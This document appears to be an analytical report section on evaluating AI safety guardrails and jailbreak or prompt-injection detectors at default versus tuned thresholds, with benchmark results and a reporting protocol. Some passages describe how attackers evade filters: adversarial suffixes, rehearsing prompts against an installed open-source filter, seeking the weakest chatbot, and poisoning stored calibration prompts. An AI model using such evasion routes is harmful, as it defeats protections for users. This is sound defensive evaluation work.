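The main argument for judging a tool at its default is that the result describes what people get if they never tune it, which a tuned result may greatly overstate. The best measurements of this gap come from intrusion prevention systems, an older kind of security product that inspects network traffic and blocks attacks. In late 2009 the testing firm NSS Labs ran 1,159 working attacks against 15 of these products from seven makers, testing each at its default or recommended settings and again after its maker had tuned it. According to Route Fifty's *Intrusion protection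 systems* (2010), the best product stopped nearly 90% of the attacks and the worst 17.3%. Tuning improved the results by 18% on average and by up to 44%, though it is unclear from the article whether these are percentage points.

Rick Moy, who ran NSS Labs, later explained on a mailing list why the firm tested both settings. He wrote that many makers shipped weak default policies to avoid false alarms while potential customers tried the product (Moy, 2011). "Unfortunately, many customers were not tuning", so the weak policy stayed in place after the sale.

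Testing the default can also reveal problems with settings other than the threshold. In *NSS Lab Report*, a thread on the customer forum of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a customer asks how tuning could have raised one product's result so much, to 93.4%. According to the reply, many of the product's detection rules only raised an alert by default, and NSS Labs counted an attack as caught only if the product blocked it. The tuned version set every rule to block. A benchmark that measured only detection would have missed this problem, as it would with Guardrails AI's log-only default.

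Another argument for testing at the default is that the maker chose it, so the maker can't complain that a tester configured the product badly. But that choice may have had little to do with protection. Moy's vendors wanted a quiet trial period, and a steering multiplier of 1.0 leaves the vector as it is. The argument also fails for tools that have no default, such as OpenAI's jailbreak check, where the tester has to pick a value or copy one from an example.

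Supporters of default testing can also argue that nobody can tune a default to the test. NSS Labs (2010) encountered such tuning when it tested protection against disguised attacks. Attackers can disguise an attack by altering the traffic that carries it, for instance by splitting it into fragments. A product can reassemble and inspect the traffic, or it can drop anything that looks altered, which also blocks legitimate traffic. NSS Labs found that several makers had switched on the second kind of protection for its test, although no customer would run a network that way. It also found that several makers turned off protection against disguised attacks by default. It therefore tests this protection at the default setting and decided to add a check for false alarms.

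But makers can also fit a default to a test if they know what the test contains. NSS Labs' *Network IPS Group Test Results Available* (2009) describes a dispute with TippingPoint, whose product had blocked 39% of common attacks in an August test. TippingPoint then paid for private testing and sent its customers hundreds of new filters, but the product improved only marginally in the next public test. TippingPoint argued that the public test must be wrong. NSS Labs uses different versions of the attacks in private and public tests, and one explanation it offers for differing results is that a maker has written filters for particular attacks instead of for the weakness they exploit. In a simpler case, NVIDIA fitted its default for detecting gibberish attacks to its own test attacks.

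Unlike a tuned setting, a default fitted to a test still has to ship with the product, so ordinary customers will notice if it causes too many false alarms.

### Arguments for testing the best setting

Testing a method at its default setting can hide what it can do. A researcher who judged ShieldGemma 2B by its low recall in *SEA-SafeguardBench* might have abandoned a good classifier because of a badly chosen threshold.

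Tuning can also change which tool wins. *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (2015) describes a competition between SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. Earlier competitions had run the solvers at their default settings. In this one, the organisers gave every solver the same amount of time for an automatic search for the best settings for each type of problem, and scored only its performance after the search. In several cases, tuning made the solvers faster by several orders of magnitude on average, and the ranking often differed substantially from the ranking at default settings.

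Searching for better settings is easier for SAT solvers than for safety filters, because a program can time a solver, but someone has to label messages before a program can score a filter. The solvers' speed-ups are therefore a poor guide to how much a filter would gain. The change in the solvers' ranking is more relevant, because guard models also differ greatly in how much a new threshold helps them.

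Supporters of tuned testing also argue that it compares tools on equal terms. Two makers may choose different trade-offs, so that one default catches more harmful messages and the other blocks fewer harmless ones, and neither result shows which classifier is better. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) therefore tests rival guardrails at several settings. Prompt Guard, the classifier in Meta's LlamaFirewall, let through 40.65% of attacks at a threshold of 0.05 and 65.31% at 0.99, and blocked no harmless messages at either. At the customary threshold of 0.5, it would have let through more attacks than at 0.05, with no fewer false alarms. The other rival, NeMo Guardrails, stopped every attack and blocked 16.22% of harmless messages at both its "balanced" and "strict" settings.

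The paper calls a threshold of about 0.03 Prompt Guard's "calibrated default", but the researchers seem to have chosen it using their own labelled data. If so, it is a tuned setting, and readers who take "default" literally would expect the paper's results from a fresh installation.

Comparing tools on equal terms also means putting equal effort into tuning them. Researchers who develop optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network during training, have argued about this for years. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) proposes that a fair comparison should include the effort of finding good settings, since an optimiser that does well after a short search may be more useful in practice than one that does slightly better after a long search. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) tested each optimiser once at the values its inventors proposed,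 and then with small, medium and large numbers of tuning runs.

T can therefore take different values for the same tool. A hypothetical filter might reach 0.70 with 100 labelled examples and 0.90 with 10,000, while a rival reaches 0.80 with either. In the formula, T should be the performance that users who tune the tool actually get, which is probably lower than what the maker's engineers can get.

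Tuned testing suits buyers who would configure the tool anyway. AV-Comparatives, a lab that tests antivirus software, lets makers configure their business products because system administrators normally configure them. Its *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026) warns that some business products come with all their protection turned off. These products would score zero in a test at the default, though hardly any administrator would knowingly run them that way. This case for tuned testing is weaker when a tool appears to work before anyone has configured it, as Guardrails AI's two-line example does.

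Of the 16 products in that test, only K7's ran at its defaults. CrowdStrike, for example, had set its product to "Extra Aggressive". K7's product blocked 197 of 200 web-based attacks, as many as CrowdStrike's, but it had the lowest score on malicious files, at 96.0%. As the lab notes, the other 15 results don't apply to a company that installs one of those products and keeps the default settings.

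Finally, a test at the default can reward makers for choosing a default that looks good. The US government's energy test for televisions shows how this can happen. The environmental group NRDC ran its own tests and reported in *TVs May Be Consuming $1.2 Billion More Energy Than Expected* that some televisions turned off their energy-saving features when the owner changed the main picture setting. On some Samsung sets, a slight change to brightness or contrast was enough. NRDC says owners got little or no warning. It estimated that if a third of owners of the newer large sets changed the picture setting, those sets would use almost 10 terawatt-hours more electricity over their lifetimes.

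LG rejected the accusation. Samsung replied that most users keep the default viewing settings for as long as they own the television, according to Next TV's *Samsung, LG, Vizio Accused of Exploiting TV Energy Standards*. NRDC's estimate is consistent with this, since it puts the share of owners who keep the default at two thirds. The official test could therefore have been accurate for most owners and still have missed a large amount of electricity.

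Tuned testing alone doesn't remove this incentive. Some makers still blocked legitimate traffic in NSS Labs' test. AV-Comparatives has two rules to discourage this. A maker must keep the same settings in all of the year's business tests, so it can't choose maximum protection for one test and maximum speed for another. The lab also counts false alarms and refuses certification to products that raise too many.

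### Companies, messages and harm

Business spending on AI is heavily concentrated, so if the largest companies tune their safety tools, the share of companies at the default may be far higher than the share of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the top 1% of spenders provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, according to the corporate spending platform Ramp. Two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for close to a quarter of Anthropic's revenue at one point in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*. In July 2026, the top 1% of US businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI, compared with $11.95 at the median company, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI*.

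If most of these large customers tune their filters, this is a serious objection to judging tools by their defaults, but Ramp's figures don't show who tunes. The figures also measure spending, which is only a rough guide to the number of messages. Part of the gap in spending comes from agents, which produce far more text per user than a chatbot does. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (2026) reports that companies in the top tenth by usage generated 8.3 times as much output per active user as typical ones in June, up from 2.6 times in January. Much of that output is probably code, for which a hate speech filter has little relevance.

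Recall is measured only on harmful messages, so weighting it by share of all messages would be wrong even if that share were known exactly. Suppose the largest 1% of companies handle 80% of a million messages and all tune their filters, while the other 99% keep the default. If 0.5% of messages in the large companies' products are harmful and 4% in the small companies' products are, the large companies have 4,000 harmful messages and the small ones have 8,000. Tools A and B then compare as follows.

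| What is counted | Share at the default | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 99% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Messages | 20% | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Harmful messages | 67% | 0.70 | 0.77 |

B does better when results are weighted by company, A when they are weighted by message, and B again when they are weighted by harmful message. Only the last row gives the share of harmful messages that the tool would catch. B's lead in that row depends on the invented harm rates, and with equal rates A would do better. For false alarms, the right weight is the share of harmless messages.

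There is little evidence on where harmful messages are concentrated. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That figure can't fill in the table, because a customer can break commercial terms without harming anyone, and the article doesn't give these customers' share of all customers. A full calculation would also weight each harmful message by its likely damage, since one that makes an agent send a payment to a thief may matter more than a thousand insults.

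### Attackers who can choose their target

All of these averages depend on the assumption that a tool's settings don't affect where people send harmful messages. Someone who wants instructions for writing malware can ask many chatbots and use whichever one answers, so the relevant number is the lowest level of protection among them. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* models such situations as a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker goes after the least protected party.

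In this game, B is better than A even if 99% of companies tune their filters, because the attacker will look for the remaining 1%, where B catches 75% of harmful messages and A only 60%. The objection therefore strengthens the case for testing the default. But if even one company with an equally capable model has turned its filter off, the attacker can go there, and which filter the others bought doesn't matter.

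Criminals do move to weaker targets. *The Iterated Weakest Link* describes what happened after British banks introduced payment cards with a chip and a PIN. Fraud in shops fell as expected, but criminals adapted faster than the banks had foreseen. They kept cloning British cards and used the copies to withdraw money from foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives a reason not to judge protection by its weakest point in every case. Most internet users have some weakness, yet most come to no harm in a given year. The paper argues that this is because criminals who attack people in bulk need to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs more than the accounts are worth. Everyone's precautions together reduce that average profit, so against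 these attackers average protection is a better measure than the weakest.

How far this applies to chatbots depends on what the attacker wants. A script can test a chatbot's filter with a few messages, so finding a weak one takes much less effort than researching people's pets. Someone who only wants a harmful answer can therefore try different chatbots until one gives it. But a thief who wants to empty accounts at a particular bank has to get past that bank's filter, so the average and weakest settings elsewhere matter little to the bank.

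A widely used default also gives attackers a chance to practise. They can install an open-source filter on their own computers, try prompts until one gets through, and then use that prompt against every product that runs the same filter at the same threshold. Recall measured on a fixed set of prompts would overstate these products' protection against such an attacker. Products with a stricter tuned threshold might still catch the prompt.

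### Which question each test answers

The testing lab AV-Comparatives chooses settings according to who will use the product. *Which settings and conditions are used for your tests?* explains that the lab tests home products at their defaults because surveys show that most home users keep them. The one exception is a feature that detects unwanted applications. The lab tests business products as their makers configure them, and it warns readers not to compare the two sets of results.

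AI safety tools are harder to divide this way because a two-person startup and a large bank may install the same filter. But a single buyer only needs to know whether it will tune the tool, not what share of users keep the default settings.

| Who is asking | What they want to know | Setting to test |
|---|---|---|
| A small company with no labelled data | How well will the filter work if we install it and leave it alone? | The default, including what happens after a detection |
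| A large company with a moderation team | How well could it work on our messages, for the effort we can afford? | Tuned on the company's own data |
| A researcher comparing methods | Which method separates harmful from harmless messages better? | Tuned with equal effort, at the same false positive rate |
| A regulator | How much harmful content gets through across all products? | The settings in use, weighted by harmful messages |
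| The tool's maker | Which default would protect the most people? | Several possible defaults, counting users who switch the tool off |

With the invented figures, the small company should buy B, and the large company should buy A if it has the data and staff to reach A's tuned performance.

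## How should evaluations report results at the default?

An evaluation can help both a small company that keeps a filter's default settings and a large one that tunes them, but only if it states which settings produced each number. Many evaluations report a single score, so neither company can tell how well the filter would work for it.

### What an average over thresholds hides

Researchers often summarise a filter's performance by the area under its ROC curve, an average over all thresholds. That average includes thresholds that hardly any product would use, such as those that would block half of all harmless messages.

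In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal signals. They tested four detectors on four chat models, with twelve families of attack. The table gives averages over the twelve families for the three best detectors on Llama 3 8B.

| Detector | Area under the ROC curve | Recall, aiming for 5% false positives | Recall, aiming for 1% false positives |
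|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |

MTK has the largest area but the lowest recall at the 1% target, where the linear probe catches more than twice as many attacks. No detector's recall at that target exceeds 41.6% on any of the four models.

An average over attack families can hide a near-total failure on one of them. Against an attack called SAA, which adds a specially chosen suffix to a harmful request, MTK on Llama 3 had an area under the curve of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at the 5% false positive target. On Llama 2, its recall against the same attack rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, so either operating point alone would mislead a reader.

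A high area under the curve is also a poor guide to how many flags are correct. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.9985 for a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker slips into text a model reads. At the detector's tuned threshold, 89% of its flags were correct when one message in ten was an attack, but only 7% would be correct if one in a thousand were.

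Results at the default have their own weakness. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) objects that F1 at a fixed threshold "measures threshold placement, not detection quality". The detector in that paper splits a document into windows and flags the whole document if any window scores above the threshold. If each harmless window has a probability p of a false alarm, and the windows are independent, a harmless document with N windows has a probability of

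1 − (1 − p)^N

of raising one. With p at 1% and the 402 windows of a 2,000-word document, that is 98%. The detector can therefore look excellent on short emails and useless on long reports, although it separates harmful from harmless documents almost equally well in both. To keep false alarms at 1% for the long document, a developer would need a p of about 0.0025%.

To answer this objection and still serve developers who keep the default threshold of 0.5, an evaluation can report the tool's recall and false positive rate at that threshold, along with its recall at a fixed false positive rate.

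*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports results for PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector, at its default threshold and at a stricter one. The test used the outputs of software tools in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents. At the default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the injections and wrongly flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. At a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, it caught 2.1% of the injections. Reporting only the 73.1% would make PIGuard look fairly good, while reporting only the 2.1% would make it look as if it did almost nothing. Together, the results show that PIGuard catches most of these injections only by raising many false alarms.

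### Choosing the threshold on the test data

Reported accuracy is too high if a researcher picks the threshold that does best on a set of messages and reports the result on that same set. Suppose a filter gives random scores and half of all new messages are harmful, so the filter is right half the time on new messages. A researcher tests it on two harmful messages (H) and two harmless ones (N) and keeps whichever threshold gives the highest accuracy. The scores can order the Hs and Ns in six ways, all equally likely.

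| Order, highest score first | What a best threshold flags | Accuracy on the four messages |
|---|---|---|
| H H N N | The top two | 100% |
| H N H N | The top one | 75% |
| H N N H | The top one | 75% |
| N H H N | The top three | 75% |
| N H N H | Nothing | 50% |
| N N H H | Nothing | 50% |

The average is 71%, although the filter is worthless. The extra 21 points come from choosing a threshold that happened to suit these four messages. A larger test reduces the bias because luck has less influence on the result.

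Medical researchers Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this bias in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* by repeatedly drawing simulated studies from the pooled results of 44,503 people. When a study chose its cut-off and measured accuracy on the same people, it overstated recall by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants and 1.8 points with 1,000. About 10% of the people had major depression, so a study of 100 had about ten cases. A safety test with ten harmful messages could have a similar problem, though the size of the bias would depend on the filter.

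Liu's results at 1% false positives have some of this bias, as the paper acknowledges, because Liu set each threshold on the same harmless outputs used to measure the false positive rate. The main AgentDojo test counts 195 harmless outputs three times, once for each attack, for a total of 585. One per cent of the 195 is about two outputs, so a couple of unusual ones can move the threshold a long way. For one detector, a Llama model that Liu prompted to act as a judge, the 95% interval for recall runs from 26.6% to 75.2%.

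Using separate data removes this bias, but the threshold may still be wrong if the data doesn't resemble real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions. At that threshold, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts that real users had typed into a chatbot. On Llama 2, average recall fell from 96.5% to 57.0% when the researchers reset the threshold using real users' prompts. Much of the apparent protection had come from a threshold that flagged too many harmless prompts, which the curated data didn't reveal.

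The same selection bias can enter through settings other than the threshold. MTK draws its reference examples at random, and its makers published one random seed, the number that determines the draw, for each chat model. Tehabsim and colleagues compared each published seed with about 50 others and found that it gave the highest average area on three models and the second highest on the fourth. They don't speculate about how the makers chose the seeds, but they recommend reporting results for several seeds.

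### Which settings did published comparisons use?

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, compared commercial services and open-source guards on ten sets of prompts. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products tested. They don't report the threshold, version or test date for the services from Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI or for Guardrails AI, so a reader can't tell whether these ran at their defaults.

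Some results suggest that settings mattered a lot. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored an F1 of 0.010 on one set of attacks and 1.000 on three sets of harmless prompts. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 0.994 on a set of advanced jailbreaks but 0.112 on a set of harmless role-play prompts. If each of those sets contains only one kind of prompt, Azure caught about 0.5% of the attacks in the first set, and Bedrock wrongly flagged about 94% of the role-play prompts. A lenient threshold could explain Azure's result, and so could running the test with its jailbreak detection off.

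The ranking at the top could easily change. Averaged over the five attack sets, Enkrypt AI's service scores 0.935 and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails 0.929. Enkrypt AI's researchers helped create three of those sets, and on the other two NeMo Guardrails leads 0.927 to 0.892. Enkrypt AI's service did better than NeMo Guardrails on three of the five sets of harmless prompts, so a stricter threshold might have raised its recall but removed that advantage.

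Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* does state its settings. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells its own AI security products. In tests that ended before 10 March 2025, the team turned on every safety filter on three cloud platforms and set every threshold to its strictest level. The filters on users' prompts produced the following results:

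| Platform | Jailbreak prompts blocked, of 123 | Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 (53%) | 1 |
| Platform 2 | 112 (91%) | 6 |
| Platform 3 | 114 (92%) | 131 |

A filter can't catch more at a looser setting than at its strictest, so these recall figures are upper limits on what customers get at the defaults. Platform 1's default would probably catch about half at most. (Unit 42's counts for it, 65 blocked and 51 missed, don't quite add up.) The other two could easily swap places, because they differ by only two prompts and their defaults may be loosened by different amounts. If both of their defaults are very lenient, Platform 1 could come first.

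False alarms could also change at the default setting. Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were maths questions, and its default might let most of those through. A buyer who relied on this test could reject the platform because of a problem that appears only at a setting nobody would use. Unit 42 doesn't name the platforms, so the buyer can't look up their defaults.

The choice of filter also affected few of the final answers. All three platforms ran the same language model, which refused 109 of the 123 jailbreak prompts without a filter.

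Two other tests suggest that readers can tell little about a product's performance from its name unless they also know its configuration. In Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI marked every prompt as malicious, while LLM Guard marked every prompt as harmless. Yet Kuamr and colleagues found that NeMo Guardrails allowed nearly all the ordinary requests in one of their sets. In September 2026, Red Hat ran two NeMo Guardrails configurations on the same benchmark. The one that searched for suspicious text patterns caught 16.5% of attacks, while the one that used a trained classifier caught 82.3% and raised slightly fewer false alarms.

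### A reporting protocol

An evaluation that followed these steps would avoid most of the problems above.

1. Record the tool's version, the date and the value of every setting, including the ones nobody changed.
2. Run the untouched default first. Note what a user would see after a detection, and what happens when the check can't run. If the tool has no default, use the first example in its documentation and say so.
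3. Tune the tool on data that is separate from the test data. State how many labelled examples and how many hours of work this took.
4. Report recall and the false positive rate at the default and at the tuned setting. For comparisons between tools, also report recall at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%.
5. Show the curve of operating points between the default and the tuned setting, for each kind of attack.
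6. Repeat the test in the other languages that the tool's users write in.
7. Test again when the maker changes a default or replaces the underlying model.
8. Publish the default share if anyone knows it, and say whether it is a share of users, of messages or of harmful messages.

"Every setting" in the first step includes how the software presents text to the detector. One of Liu's detectors, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of a text. In τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, it flagged 85.6% of harmless outputs under the generic label "other" but only 4.4% under the label for tool results. Both runs used the same threshold, so readers couldn't explain the difference from a report that listed only the threshold.

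*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) shows how to carry out the third and fourth steps. The researchers chose each threshold on validation data, held it fixed for all the tests, and separately reported recall at preset false positive rates. The models that ranked prompts best did not always perform best when few false alarms were acceptable.

The sixth step matters because a threshold that works in English can fail in other languages, as *SEA-SafeguardBench* found for Burmese. Tehabsim and colleagues found the same for harmful requests in Zulu. On these requests, MTK on Llama 2 had an area under the curve of 0.902 but caught only 3.4% of them at the 5% target.

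Evaluations should also report delay, since a slow check gives developers a reason to turn it off. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found that evaluations of guardrails often overlook false alarms and computing overhead. They propose reporting how much response time and memory a guardrail adds, alongside its detection results.

### The protocol applied to Prompt Guard 2

Liu's study tests the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, which belongs to the family of classifiers that Meta's LlamaFirewall uses, and reports much of the information the protocol specifies. BIPIA, the third benchmark in the table, contains attacks hidden in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

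| Item | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) |
|---|---|
| Tester and date | Liu, October 2026 |
| Settings | Threshold of 0.5; splits long texts into segments of 512 tokens and uses the highest score |
| False positive rate at the default | 0.6% on AgentDojo, 0.0% on τ-bench |
| Tasks with at least one false alarm at the default | 2.1% on AgentDojo, 0.0% on τ-bench |
| Recall at the default | Not reported; at most 57.9% on τ-bench |
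| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 69.4% on AgentDojo, 57.9% on τ-bench, 10.4% on BIPIA |
| Data for choosing the 1% threshold | The harmless items in each test |
| Curve between the two settings | Not reported |
| Results by language | Not reported |
| After a detection | LlamaFirewall returns "block"; the developer's code has to stop the message |
| Default share | Not published |

On τ-bench the default raised no false alarms, so it must be at least as strict as the threshold that allowed a 1% false positive rate, and it can't catch more attacks than that threshold does. Recall at that threshold is therefore an upper limit on recall at the default.

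The most important missing figure is recall at the default threshold of 0.5. Without it, a developer can see that the default rarely interrupts an agent's work but not how many attacks it misses. If recall were 55% on τ-bench, lowering the threshold would hardly be worth the trouble. If it were 20%, a lower threshold could nearly triple the number of attacks caught while wrongly flagging one in a hundred harmless outputs.

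### What the protocol costs

Labelling the messages takes much longer than running the tests. Red Hat's two evaluations took about one minute and three minutes on a laptop. With 400 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, a tester could measure a recall of 80% to within about 4 percentage points and a false positive rate of 1% to within about 0.6 percentage points. A separate tuning set of the same size would bring the total to 2,800 messages. At half a minute each, labelling them would take about 23 hours, and each further language would need its own set.

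Finding the harmful messages may be harder than labelling them. If 1% of a product's messages are harmful, someone would have to read about 40,000 to find 400. Most testers would use public collections of attacks instead, but the tool's maker may have trained on those. For example, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA at a 1% false positive rate, but Liu found 1,116 BIPIA examples in PIGuard's training data. The attacks Liu tested it on were not among those examples, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of text.

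A two-person startup probably can't do all this, but it could do the first two steps in an afternoon with a few dozen of its own messages. That would be enough to discover that a check only writes to a log. The tool's maker is better placed to do the rest, because one evaluation can serve thousands of customers. An outside tester should then repeat at least part of it, since the maker has an interest in the result.

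Defaults change often. Google, Microsoft, Guardrails AI and Anthropic have all changed important ones, and developers can learn little about Gemini's current default from a result for its 2024 one. But testers can still keep up, because most of the labelling only has to be done once, and a tester who has kept the labels can rerun the default in minutes. Frequent changes are also a reason to test, because customers may not notice them otherwise.

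Some retests don't need new labels. Shire and Kim propose storing the harmless prompts that a developer used to set a threshold and scoring them again after each update of the underlying model. In the first part of their study, a check based on those scores detected 91.8% of the cases where the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on the area under the ROC curve detected 1.9%. Resetting the threshold on the stored prompts brought the average false positive rate back to within 4% of its target. The developer has to protect the stored prompts, because when the researchers replaced 1% of them with high-scoring harmful prompts, the reset filter caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

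### Dangerous capabilities and safeguards

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what someone could get a model to do, such as plan a cyberattack. If a tester keeps the default settings and the model fails, a more skilled user might still succeed with better prompts, extra tools or further training, in which case the test would be falsely reassuring. Testers therefore use elicitation, which means trying to draw out the most the model can do.

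Tuning a safeguard before testing it can give false reassurance. A cautious tester should therefore put the effort into the attack in both cases, and attack the safeguard as shipped. Liu used published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors, as did Tehabsim and colleagues, so even their low recall figures may overstate how well the detectors would catch a determined attacker.

Official guidance covers elicitation in more detail than the shipped state of safeguards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 of the code as requiring signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to the abilities of likely misusers and to the model's expected use. On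 safeguards, the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recognises the importance of continuously assessing whether measures against systemic risk work. But the chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, so it doesn't cover a company that only sells a guardrail library.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that includes the UK AI Security Institute, published its joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guidance warns that a model may not display all its capabilities under default settings, and that elicitation can overfit, which is the same problem as choosing a threshold on the test data. Evaluators should document each change they make, the reason for it and its effect on the results, and test under conditions close to real use where practical.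 All of this would suit tests of safeguards, though the document's scope excludes them.

The network's guidance builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and asked for comments by the end of March. The draft covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, and NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. Someone testing a guardrail library can use much of the advice in these documents but still has to decide which settings to test.

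Two European laws regulate defaults directly. Article 25 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to ensure that by default they process only the personal data they need for each purpose. For a company with a moderation filter, this affects how long it can keep users' messages in logs and who can read them, and it may limit the use of real messages for tuning. The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main requirements apply from December 2027, requires makers of digital products to ship them with a secure default configuration, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. A guardrail library sold commercially would probably count as a digital product under the Act, so its maker might have to justify a jailbreak check that is off by default or fails open. But the Act concerns cybersecurity, so it would hardly affect the threshold of a toxic-language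 filter, and neither law sets a minimum recall.
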